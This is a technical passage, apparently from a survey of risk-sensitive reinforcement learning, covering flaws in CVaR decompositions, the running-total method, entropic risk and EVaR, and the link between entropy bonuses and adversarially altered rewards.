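If the agent must commit to an action first, the adversary chooses 0.4 against the gamble and 1 against the safe action, which gives the correct values of −14 and 0. In the Bellman equation, the agent takes the better action in each row, so the adversary can push the return no lower than 4. No policy has a CVaR of 4, because an agent in state A cannot observe the probability that the imaginary adversary gave to that state and so cannot base its action on it.

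In this example, the error affects only the estimated value, provided that the agent breaks the tie at 0.6 in favour of the safe action. Hau and colleagues also give a variant with three actions in state A, in which the agent chooses the wrong policy. At level 0.5 the equation gives a value of 100, but the corresponding policy has a true CVaR of 0. An action that the method never selects at any level would have given 50. Hau and colleagues can make this loss arbitrarily large, at any level strictly between 0 and 1, by adjusting the rewards and the starting probabilities.

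In the variant, state B gives a reward of 200 and the safe action in state A again gives 0. The computed policy takes the safe action in A if the level there is at most 0.5 and a gamble if it is higher. If the adversary leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, the level in A is 0.5 and the expected return is (0 + 200)/2, which gives the 100. Making A certain would raise the level to 1, where the policy takes the gamble, whose average reward is at least 100, so the adversary gains nothing. But in an actual run the level in A is always 0.5, so the agent always takes the safe action there, half of all runs return 0, and the CVaR is 0.

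This error is dangerous because it overstates the policy's robustness. The computed value of 100 would guarantee an expected return of at least 100 in every environment within a budget of 2. But the policy earns 0 in an environment that always starts in state A, which is within that budget.

Hau and colleagues' result contradicts two of Chow and colleagues' theorems and undermines a series of later methods, including Rigter's Bayes-adaptive method for applying CVaR across several models. Proposition 1 still holds because it concerns a fixed policy. The failure counts on the obstacle map also remain valid, although the CVaR policy in that experiment may not have been the best available. Hau and colleagues suspect that the flaw went unnoticed because the decomposition works for evaluating a fixed policy.

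They also found that a recursion over risk levels gives the optimal policy for value-at-risk, the quantile at which the worst α fraction ends. They write value-at-risk as a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level among the next states, and this maximization can be swapped with the one over policies. However, value-at-risk is not a concave risk measure, so it has no dual representation and does not correspond to an adversary.

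### One policy for all levels

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that, for any deterministic policy that depends on the risk level, the value from the recursion is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when one can assign a level to every partial history so that the levels reproduce the trajectory weights of a true worst case, the weights average to one at every step, and the policy takes the observed actions at the assigned levels.

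In the variant above, these conditions conflict. The true worst case for the safe action puts all the probability on state A, which requires a risk level of 1 in that state, but the policy takes the safe action only at levels up to 0.5. This conflict cannot occur with a policy that ignores the risk level, and the value of such a policy is always correct.

Godbout and Durand also showed that the method cannot provide its main attraction, a single policy that is optimal for every starting level. In the same variant, the best action in state A is the safe one if the starting level is 0.25, the gamble if it is 0.75, and the remaining action if it is 0.5. In all three cases the level on arrival in A is 0.5. A table with one entry for "state A, level 0.5" would therefore need three different actions in that entry, whatever algorithm fills it in. Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate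 policy for each level of interest. They leave open whether a suitable policy without an evaluation error always exists for one chosen level.

A user can at least check a particular result. The value from the recursion is never below the best achievable CVaR, because responding to the adversary can only help the agent. If the computed policy's CVaR in simulation matches that value, no policy can do better. Otherwise, a better policy could gain at most the difference between the two. In the variant, the difference is 100 and the best policy gains 50. The check still works with interpolation, because the interpolation error is in the same direction. Chow and colleagues call their interpolated value a conservative estimate, but their own bound places it at or below the optimal cost, so it is optimistic.

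### Needless caution after good luck

The recursion can also make an agent too cautious. If the adversary gives a next state zero weight, the risk level there is zero and the remaining budget is infinite. From then on, the policy minimizes the highest possible cost, however unlikely. Rigter and colleagues showed that static CVaR does not require this.

Suppose that with probability 0.1 a robot finds its corridor blocked and incurs a cost of 10 regardless of its actions. Otherwise it chooses between a slow route that always costs 4 and a fast route that costs 1 with probability 0.99 and 9 with probability 0.01. At level 0.1, the adversary makes the blocked corridor certain, so the level in the open corridor is zero and the robot takes the slow route, whose worst case is 4 rather than 9. But the blocked runs make up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the CVaR is 10 with either route, and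 taking the slow one only raises the expected cost from about 2.0 to 4.6.

Rigter and colleagues address this by choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among all those with the best CVaR. The agent starts cautiously and takes more risks once no outcome can affect the CVaR. They report significantly lower expected costs than with Chow and colleagues' method in all four of their test domains, one of which used traffic-sensor data to simulate journey times on a road network. In the corridor example, the robot can take the fast route without weakening its guarantee, because the worst expected cost within the adversary's budget is 10 either way. However, the method relies on the same flawed recursion. Rigter and colleagues published it a year before the counterexample appeared, and they treated the recursion's value as the optimal CVaR.

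### Keeping track of the running total

The other summary of the past, the total so far, leads to an exact method. The previous section derived an upper limit on the expected cost under any admissible weights. For returns, the same argument gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{z}\Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where (z − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold z. For a fixed z, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. This is an ordinary expected-value problem, except that the agent has to know its running total to tell how far it is from z. Chow and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with the proof that the current state and the running total are all it needs to know. The designer solves the problem for many thresholds and keeps the best result. Because choosing the policy and choosing the threshold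 are both maximizations, their order does not matter, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect this approach.

Applied to the first counterexample, the expression in braces takes these values:

| Threshold z | Gamble | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 10 | −14 | 0 |
| 100 | −50 | −90 |

For each action, the expression is piecewise linear in z and changes slope only at possible returns, so these four thresholds are enough to find the maximum. The highest entry is 0, which is the true optimum.

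How hard the enlarged state space is to handle depends on the costs. The usual objection is that the running total is continuous and has no fixed limits, but with ten doorsteps it can take only eleven values. On the obstacle map that Chow and colleagues used to demonstrate their approximation, every move costs 1 and a collision ends the run, so the total depends only on the number of moves. They treat 200 moves as the effective length of a run, which gives about 660,000 pairs of state and total. With four actions per state, each threshold would take about 2.6 million simple updates, so the exact method would have been practical on an ordinary computer even with a hundred thresholds.

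When costs vary continuously, the possible totals can multiply at every step. The designer then has to round them to a grid, and a suitable spacing depends on the scale of the costs. Godbout and Durand still see a practical advantage in risk levels, which always lie between 0 and 1, so the same spacing can work in any problem.

### Learning from the worst runs

Neither kind of table is feasible for a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. The alternative is a policy gradient method, which represents the policy by a neural network and adjusts its parameters in the direction that improves the objective. Holding z at its best value, the α-quantile q, and differentiating the formula above gives

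$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}\,(R-q)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the indicator 1{R ≤ q} is 1 for runs at or below the quantile and 0 for all others. The method needs no second player and no table of risk levels, but as Chow and colleagues note, it finds only a local optimum.

The CVaR method also leaves most of its data unused. At α = 0.05, only about 50 of every 1,000 simulated runs influence the update. A method that maximizes the expected return learns from all 1,000, so the CVaR method needs roughly twenty times as many runs to have the same number of useful ones.

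Sometimes the worst runs contain no information about how to improve the policy. For example, the robot crosses the room with probability 0.9 for a return of 10 and otherwise falls for a return of 0. At α = 0.05 the worst runs are all falls, so q is 0 and R − q is 0 in every run used to compute the gradient. The gradient is therefore zero, even though nine out of ten runs are successes the robot could learn from. The CVaR begins to improve only once the robot falls in fewer than 5 percent of runs, and a zero gradient does not move the policy toward that threshold.

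Greenberg and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They begin training at a level near 1, where successful runs still count, and gradually lower it to the target. They also sample difficult conditions more often than the nominal model would, so that a larger share of the runs is informative. This requires a simulator whose conditions the designer can control. The sampler also does part of what the adversary does, since it makes bad conditions more frequent.

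### What the rectangular problem costs

Solving a rectangular robust problem takes less computation than any of these tabular methods for static CVaR. Nested CVaR is one such problem, and an algorithm for it stores one value per state on the obstacle map. Each move leads to at most four neighbouring cells, so finding the adversary's best response takes little more than sorting four values. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Chow and colleagues used, 200 rounds of updates shrink the initial error to less than 0.01 percent. Those rounds require about 2.6 million small sorts, which take seconds on a present-day computer. The running-total method needs about as many updates for every threshold it tries. The recursion over risk levels stores 21 times as many values, solves linear programs to update them, and may still return the wrong policy.

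In small problems, then, static CVaR takes more computation than a rectangular robust objective. The reason to prefer it is that its adversary is less extreme over long runs.

The comparison changes when the states are continuous and the adversary's best response can no longer be found by sorting a few values. A CVaR gradient avoids the second network and the instability of explicit adversarial training, but it uses only a fraction α of its simulated runs. Which method needs less computation therefore depends largely on how much computation each run takes.

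## Exponential utility and an adversary that pays for changing the dynamics

Static CVaR is hard to optimize because its adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory, so its options at each step depend on what it did earlier. Entropic risk replaces the budget with a penalty. The adversary can change the transition probabilities by any amount, but each change lowers its score in proportion to the KL divergence from the nominal model. These penalties add up across steps, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of them, and ordinary backward recursion finds the best policy.

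### The price of a change

For a cost Z and nominal probabilities P, the dual representation of entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] = \max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. To prove it, define a distribution that shifts probability towards expensive outcomes:

$$Q^*(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)\,e^{\theta Z(\omega)}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta Z}]}.$$

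Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The left-hand side is the adversary's score. The last divergence is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the adversary's best choice is Q*, which gives a score equal to the entropic risk. Q* is called the exponential tilt of P.

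If the robot falls at a single doorstep with probability 0.1, a fall has a cost of 10, and θ = 0.2, then the entropic risk is 5 log(0.9 + 0.1e²) = 2.47. The adversary raises the probability of a fall to 0.45, which raises the expected cost from 1 to 4.51, and incurs a penalty of 2.04 for the change.

The tilt multiplies the odds of a fall by e², about 7.4. In general, it multiplies the odds of one outcome against another by e raised to θ times their difference in cost. CVaR limits any increase in probability to a factor of 1/α, but the tilt has no such limit, so even a small θ can produce an extreme adversary when costs differ greatly. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with θ = 0.1. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one earns 1 but has a 1 percent chance of leading to a state worth −100. An agent that maximizes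 expected return takes the risky action. Under the tilt, the probability of the bad state rises to 99.6 percent, the value of the risky action falls to −47.6, and the agent chooses the safe one.

When θ is negative, a minimum replaces the maximum. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) explains that the direction of the optimization determines the attitude to risk, so a negative θ describes a risk-seeking agent that plans for favourable dynamics.

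For positive θ, the formula gives a guarantee for every possible model at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] \le \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] + \frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

An uncertainty set gives a full guarantee for models inside it and none for models outside, whereas the guarantee from exponential utility weakens gradually as the true model moves away from the nominal one. If the doorstep is icy and the real probability of a fall is 0.3, the divergence is 0.154 and the bound is 2.47 + 0.77 = 3.24, close to the true expected cost of 3. As with CVaR, there is no guarantee if an outcome is possible under the true model but has zero probability under the nominal one.

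### Why the charges add up

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, and the logarithm in the KL divergence turns that product into a sum. For a deterministic policy, the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The price of a change at one step does not depend on what the adversary has already paid. Over a finite number of steps without discounting, the best policy satisfies

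$$V_t(s) = \min_a\Big\{c(s,a) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\theta V_{t+1}(s')}\Big\}.$$

Limiting the adversary to k changes, as in the "lightning does not strike twice" model, would require keeping count of them. Grand-Clément does this with k + 1 copies of the state set, and the agent must know how many changes have already occurred.

Static and nested entropic risk are also equal. For two doorsteps, both give 4.94, which is twice 2.47, whereas static and nested CVaR at level 0.1 gave 11 and 20. For ten doorsteps, both entropic risks give 24.7. In this example, the worst-case adversary raises the fall probability to 0.45 at every doorstep, which is a constant error, like real ice. The guarantee for a fall probability of 0.3 grows in proportion to the true cost. With ten doorsteps, the bound is 32.4 and the expected cost on ice is 30.

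### Consistency over time

Entropic risk depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost. It is also time consistent, meaning today's risk of a future cost equals today's risk of tomorrow's assessment of that cost. Few other measures have both properties. Kupper and Schachermayer proved this for an infinite horizon, and Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, showed that two periods are enough. Their theorem assumes that higher costs never lower the risk, that adding a sure cost adds the same amount to the risk, and that any possible loss counts as risky. It also assumes that every step brings new randomness rich enough to produce any distribution. Under these assumptions, the only measures with both properties are entropic risk with a constant θ and its limiting cases, the expected cost at θ = 0 and the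 worst possible cost as θ goes to infinity. θ can also be negative, but the measure then does not reward hedging.

CVaR at a level strictly between 0 and 1 therefore lacks at least one of the two properties. Static CVaR is not time consistent, and nested CVaR can assign different risks to identical cost distributions. Suppose one machine fails with probability 0.01 in a single step, and another fails only if two independent faults occur one after the other, each with probability 0.1. A failure costs 10 in both cases, so the cost distributions are identical. Nested CVaR at level 0.1 is 1 for the first machine and 10 for the second, while entropic risk with θ = 0.2 is 0.31 for both.

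Beiglböck and colleagues consider it a strong requirement that risk depend only on the final distribution, because this ignores when information arrives. They show that if the timing is allowed to matter, a designer can nest almost any one-step risk measure, including CVaR. The theorem therefore explains why entropic risk is convenient to compute, but it gives a designer worried about model error no special reason to prefer entropic risk.

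### A fixed budget for divergence

A designer may prefer to limit the adversary's total divergence to some κ instead of charging for it. The guarantee above holds for every θ, so the worst expected cost within this limit cannot exceed the smallest bound that any θ gives, and the tilt that uses exactly κ attains it:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] = \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] + \frac{\kappa}{\theta}\Big\}.$$

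If no tilt reaches the divergence limit κ, the smallest bound is the worst possible cost. With κ = log(1/α), the smallest bound is the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, at level α. This limit is just large enough to let the adversary make an event of nominal probability α certain. CVaR at level α allows only weights of at most 1/α, which have a divergence of at most log(1/α), so EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level.

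| | Two doorsteps | Ten doorsteps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, fall probability 0.3 | 6 | 30 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.2 | 4.9 | 24.7 |
| Guarantee from entropic risk for fall probability 0.3 | 6.5 | 32.4 |
| Static CVaR at level 0.1 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Static EVaR at level 0.1 | 14.8 | 35.2 |

EVaR handles lasting errors much better than CVaR does. CVaR's budget has to cover even a run of ten falls, but EVaR's limits the KL divergence, which averages the log probability ratio over the runs that occur on ice, and most of those include only a few falls. The divergence over ten doorsteps is 1.54, within the EVaR budget of 2.30, which is enough for up to fourteen icy doorsteps.

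Static EVaR is also easier to optimize than static CVaR, even though its adversary again has one budget for the whole run. The policy and θ are both chosen by minimization, so the order does not matter. The designer can solve the entropic recursion for many values of θ, add κ/θ to each result and keep the smallest total. The state does not have to include a risk level or a running total, but if the costs are discounted, the policy also depends on time.

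If the budget is renewed at every step, the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses the same formula for each state and action, so computing the adversary's best response means searching over a single number.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) treats CVaR under KL-limited model error as equivalent to EVaR at a stricter level. Its derivation bounds the combined adversary's divergence, but that adversary cannot reach every distribution within the bound, so EVaR is at best an upper limit on CVaR under model error. With no model error, the paper's formula would make CVaR and EVaR equal at the same level, but for the two doorsteps CVaR is 11 and EVaR is 14.8.

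### Linear systems and the breakdown point

Control engineers discovered the link between exponential utility and adversaries in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Suppose a robot has to stop on a mark. It ends up at x = m + w, where m is its intended distance from the mark and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s. The cost is x²/2, so the expected cost is m²/2 + s/2. The noise adds only the constant s/2, so it does not affect the best choice of m. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that in linear-quadratic problems generally, the ordinary optimal policy does not depend on the noise variance.

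Under entropic risk, it does. Working out the Gaussian integral gives

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta x^2/2}\big] = \frac{1}{1-\theta s}\cdot\frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2\theta}\log(1-\theta s), \qquad \theta s < 1.$$

The weight on m² grows by a factor of 1/(1 − θs). If moving a distance u adds u²/2 to the cost, a robot that minimizes expected cost covers half the distance to the mark. With θs = 0.5, the weight doubles and the robot covers two thirds of the distance. As θs approaches 1, it covers almost all of it.

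At θs = 1, the risk becomes infinite for every policy. The adversary can shift the mean of the noise by v for a penalty of v²/(2θs), and for large v the shift raises the cost by roughly v²/2. The penalty eventually outgrows this increase only if θs is below 1, so at θs = 1 the adversary makes the shift arbitrarily large. Whittle, who developed much of the theory of risk-sensitive control, called this point "neurotic breakdown".

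Jacobson (1973) solved the multi-step problem. He showed that the optimal controller for exponential utility is also optimal in a deterministic game where an opponent chooses the disturbances and incurs a penalty quadratic in their size. Whittle extended the theory to controllers that see the state only through noisy measurements. Glover and Doyle (1988) connected it with H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify disturbances, measured by the largest possible ratio of the sum of squared deviations to the sum of squared disturbances.

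For example, let the robot's deviation follow x′ = x/2 + w. A steady push of size w eventually produces a deviation of 2w, so the amplification is 4. The opponent gains at most 4 × w²/2 per step and incurs a penalty of w²/(2θs), so breakdown now occurs at θs = 1/4. A controller that damps disturbances more strongly can withstand a larger θ. Glover and Doyle showed that, among the controllers that keep the amplification below the limit set by θ, the risk-sensitive controller is the best by a criterion they call entropy, which is unrelated to the randomness of a policy.

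The linear-quadratic case also shows when risk sensitivity protects against events that the simulator never produces in practice. Gaussian noise gives every position some probability, so the adversary can add a steady push in any direction wherever the simulator has noise, even if no simulated run contains such a push. The penalty for the push is inversely proportional to the noise variance. For the same θ, adding noise to the simulated forces at some of the robot's joints therefore makes the adversary stronger at those joints, while joints without noise get no protection.

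### Choosing θ from data

Economists faced the same problem of choosing θ. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a decision-maker who has an approximate model and wants decisions that also work under models close to it. "Multiplier preferences" penalize divergence from that model, while "constraint preferences" set a fixed limit on it. In this literature, θ is usually the weight on the divergence penalty, which is 1/θ in the notation used here, so a large θ in an economics paper means little concern about model error.

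Hansen and Sargent set the adversary's penalty for changing the dynamics by asking how easily a statistician could use data to distinguish the nominal model from the worst-case one. If the statistician could easily reject the worst-case model, there is little reason to guard against it. They measure this with the detection error probability, which is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong model after seeing the data, averaged over the cases where each model is true.

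Suppose the designer has recorded ten crossings of real doorsteps. With θ = 0.2, the nominal fall probability is 0.1 and the worst-case one is 0.45, and a statistician who picks the model that makes the records more likely is wrong about 8 percent of the time. With a hundred crossings, the statistician is almost never wrong, so θ = 0.2 would guard against a fall probability that the records practically rule out. Lowering θ to about 0.08 reduces the worst-case fall probability to 0.2 and brings the error rate back to about 8 percent.

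This calibration can change how plausible a given θ looks. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work by Barillas and colleagues (2009) on asset prices that seemed to require implausibly large risk aversion to explain. They showed that modest doubts about the model could account for the same choices and prices. Because both explanations share one formula, we cannot tell from the agent's choices alone whether θ reflects risk aversion or distrust of the model.

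The method requires records from the deployment environment, because simulated runs contain no information about how the simulator differs from the real floor. Without these records, a designer has no detection limit to apply. The designer also has to decide whether to accept an error of 8 percent or 20 percent, however much real data is available.

### Penalized robust decision processes

For discounted problems, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, proved the equivalence between a penalized adversary and a risk-sensitive agent. Their robust objective, written for rewards, is

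$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The adversary minimizes, so the penalty appears with a plus sign. For any fixed policy, the value of this problem satisfies

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big\{r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta V^\pi(s')}\Big\}.$$

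The proof applies the dual representation at each state and action, and it works for any convex risk measure paired with its own penalty. A penalty that is zero inside a set and infinite outside it gives an ordinary rectangular robust problem, such as the one for Osogami's nested CVaR. The best policy can be deterministic and does not need to change over time.

Zhang and colleagues apply the risk measure only to the next state and take an ordinary average over actions. Older recursions, known as Markov risk measures, also apply it to the agent's own randomness. The two versions agree for deterministic policies but can differ for random ones. For the earlier coin toss between routes that cost 0 and 10, Zhang and colleagues' version gives the expected cost of 5. Including the coin in the entropic risk, with θ = 0.2, gives 7.17, as if the adversary could bias the coin, and the corresponding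 uncertainty set then changes with the policy. An entropy bonus makes the best policy random, so the two versions can lead to different optimal values, and only Zhang and colleagues' version remains equivalent to the penalized robust problem.

A designer could also apply entropic risk to the total discounted return, but later losses then count for less while the adversary's penalty for changing the dynamics stays the same. The effective θ at step t is θγᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.2, the adversary raises a fall probability of 0.1 to 0.45 at the start, but only to 0.12 twenty steps later. The best policy therefore depends on how much time has passed. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) notes that entropic risk is time consistent only if the risk aversion stays constant, so an agent that replans with the original θ may depart from its earlier plan.

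Porteus proposed a recursion with a fixed θ in 1975. Zhang and colleagues' equation for the best policy has the same form, and their robust objective discounts the penalties for changing the dynamics along with the rewards. This objective suits model error better than the direct criterion does, because model error, such as an unexpectedly icy floor, is no less likely later in the run. The drawback is that the value no longer depends only on the distribution of the discounted return.

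Thoppe and colleagues state that for policies that do not change over time, Porteus's recursion gives exactly the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. This cannot be true in general, because the recursion raises an expected exponential to the power γ, while the direct criterion takes the expectation of the γth power, which is smaller unless the remaining return is certain. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the first, treats the two as separate criteria that can rank policies differently. If rewards are never negative and every policy eventually ends the task, the gap between the two optimal values is at most K(1 − γ), where K is the longest expected duration. Both values then lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when tasks are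 much shorter than 1/(1 − γ) steps.

### Learning with exponentials

An agent that learns from samples has to estimate an expected exponential and then take its logarithm. One sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate of the exponential but a biased estimate of its logarithm. The agent can avoid this bias by learning the exponentials themselves, but these quickly leave the range that a computer can store. With a return of 200 and θ = 1, the exponential is about 10⁻⁸⁷, while the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

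Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, showed the effect on CartPole, a simulated task where a cart balances a pole. They tried two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. A network that learned the exponentials directly found a good policy in only one of the four. A network that output the logarithm, trained with gradients rescaled and clipped so that no factor grew too large, learned good policies in all four. Because CartPole is deterministic, this experiment tests numerical stability and cannot show whether the agent avoids risk. They examined that separately in risky versions of continuous control tasks.

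Their analysis also shows a problem that rescaling does not solve. The exact policy gradient averages over the states the agent would visit under the tilted dynamics, but the data come from the nominal dynamics. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. Granados and Pacheco approximate the gradient by weighting states by how often they appear in the recorded data. They prove that a small enough step improves the policy when it has a separate parameter for every state. However, the approximation still gives little weight to states that only the adversary would make common.

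Thoppe and colleagues developed two versions of Q-learning for Porteus's recursion. Q-learning is a standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state. The first version keeps a fast-moving average of the exponentials and uses its logarithm to update the values slowly. The second learns the exponentials directly, with a single update. Naskar and colleagues proved that the error of both versions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of updates.

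That rate omits a constant that grows rapidly with θ. For the single-update method, the proof relies on each update shrinking the error by a factor below 1, and this factor approaches 1 exponentially fast as θ times the range of rewards increases. Naskar and colleagues tested the methods on a grid next to a cliff, with a penalty of 30 for falling off and a discount factor of 0.9. At θ = 10, both methods learned to stay farther from the edge. But the proof's shrinking factor is then within e⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ of 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the learning speed in that experiment. The adversary also multiplies the odds of a fall by roughly e³⁰⁰ at this θ, so the agent is in effect planning for the worst outcome that the nominal model allows.

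Zhang and colleagues found a similar constraint when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The number of samples in their guarantee contains the factor

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\theta}\,e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)}\Big)^2,$$

and they recommend a θ on the scale of 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so at θ = 1 − γ the adversary can multiply odds by at most e. It could then raise a fall probability of 0.1 to no more than 0.23. With γ = 0.99, making θ ten times larger would increase the required number of samples in the bound by a factor of about 660,000. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the exponential growth comes from their proof or from the problem itself, though they cite related results that suggest the latter.

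Thoppe and colleagues' safe-or-risky example shows why some of this growth is probably unavoidable. The transition to the bad state has probability 0.01 but accounts for 99.6 percent of the expected exponential. A dataset with 100 samples of the risky action has a 37 percent chance of not containing that transition, and the risky action then looks harmless.

For tasks that continue indefinitely, an agent can minimize the long-run average of the entropic risk per step, which removes the complications of discounting. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, describe the corresponding adversary, which maximizes the average cost minus the average KL penalty. A robot that crosses identical doorsteps forever would have a risk of 2.47 per doorstep at θ = 0.2. Their algorithms rescale the exponentials at every update, and halving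 the error takes about four times as many samples, again with constants that depend on the problem. Mirza and colleagues assume that under every policy the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so their analysis does not cover a fall that the robot cannot recover from.

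## Entropy bonuses and worst-case rewards

An entropy bonus swaps the roles in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The agent now chooses the probabilities of its own actions, and the adversary chooses the rewards instead of the probabilities. The entropy-regularized return of any policy exactly equals its lowest expected return over a particular set of altered rewards.

### From entropy to altered rewards

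Take a single decision among n actions. For any numbers x(a), one per action,

$$\log\sum_a e^{x(a)} = \max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a)\,x(a) + H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the Donsker–Varadhan formula with a uniform nominal distribution. In the language of convex analysis, the left-hand side is the convex conjugate of negative entropy. For a fixed policy π it is never below the expression in braces, and the two are equal when x(a) = log π(a). Rearranging gives

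$$H(\pi) = \min_x\Big\{\log\sum_a e^{x(a)} - \sum_a \pi(a)\,x(a)\Big\}.$$

Now let r̃(a) be an altered reward and set x(a) = (r(a) − r̃(a))/τ. Multiplying by the temperature τ and adding the expected nominal reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \tau H(\pi) = \min_{\tilde r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] + \tau\log\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau}\Big\}.$$

The last term is the adversary's penalty. Raising every altered reward by c adds c to the expected reward and takes c off the penalty, so the adversary loses nothing by shifting its rewards until the penalty is zero. The penalty then becomes a constraint:

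$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \tau H(\pi) = \min_{\tilde r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] \;:\; \sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau} \le 1\Big\}.$$

The worst-case reward is r̃(a) = r(a) − τ log π(a).

An entropy bonus also arises from a forecasting game. The adversary assigns a probability q(a) to each action and must add −τ log q(a) to the reward of the action the agent takes. The term −log q(a) is the logarithmic loss, a standard score for forecasts, which is small when the forecast gave that action a high probability. The adversary's best forecast is the agent's own policy, which leaves an average loss equal to the policy's entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) analysed such games in statistics. They showed that if a forecaster knows only that the true distribution lies in a given set, the distribution in that set with the highest entropy is both the hardest to forecast and the safest forecast. Eysenbach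 and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. Their motivating example is rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a player who always plays rock.

### A bandit with two arms

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay 2 and 1, with τ = 1. The best policy plays each arm in proportion to the exponential of its reward, so it plays arm 1 with probability 0.731. The worst-case rewards are 2 − log 0.731 = 2.313 for arm 1 and 1 − log 0.269 = 2.313 for arm 2. The regularized return is also 2.313, the sum of an expected reward of 1.731 and an entropy of 0.582.

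Both altered rewards are higher than the nominal ones, so this "adversary" only makes the agent better off. The constraint always has this effect because the terms in the sum are positive and add up to at most one. No term can exceed one, so no altered reward can be below the nominal one. The nominal reward is outside the set because it makes every term equal to one and the sum equal to n. A guarantee for this set therefore does not protect against errors that lower rewards.

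The remedy is to replace the entropy with the negative of the KL divergence from the uniform policy, which subtracts τ log n from the objective. The constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau} \le 1,$$

and the nominal reward now lies on the edge of the set. In the bandit, the worst-case reward is 1.620 on both arms. The adversary takes 0.380 off the favoured arm and adds 0.620 to the other.

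| Policy | Expected nominal reward | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.307 |
| Arm 1 with probability 0.731 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| Each arm with probability 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.193 | 1.5 |

The last two columns differ by log 2 in every row, so they rank the policies identically, but only the last column corresponds to an adversary that can lower a reward. With the divergence in place of the entropy, the set of rewards includes the training reward and grows with the strength of the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) used this normalization to correct a misleading impression from plots in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper, which suggested that maximum-entropy training gives no robustness around the training reward and that a stronger bonus might even reduce robustness.

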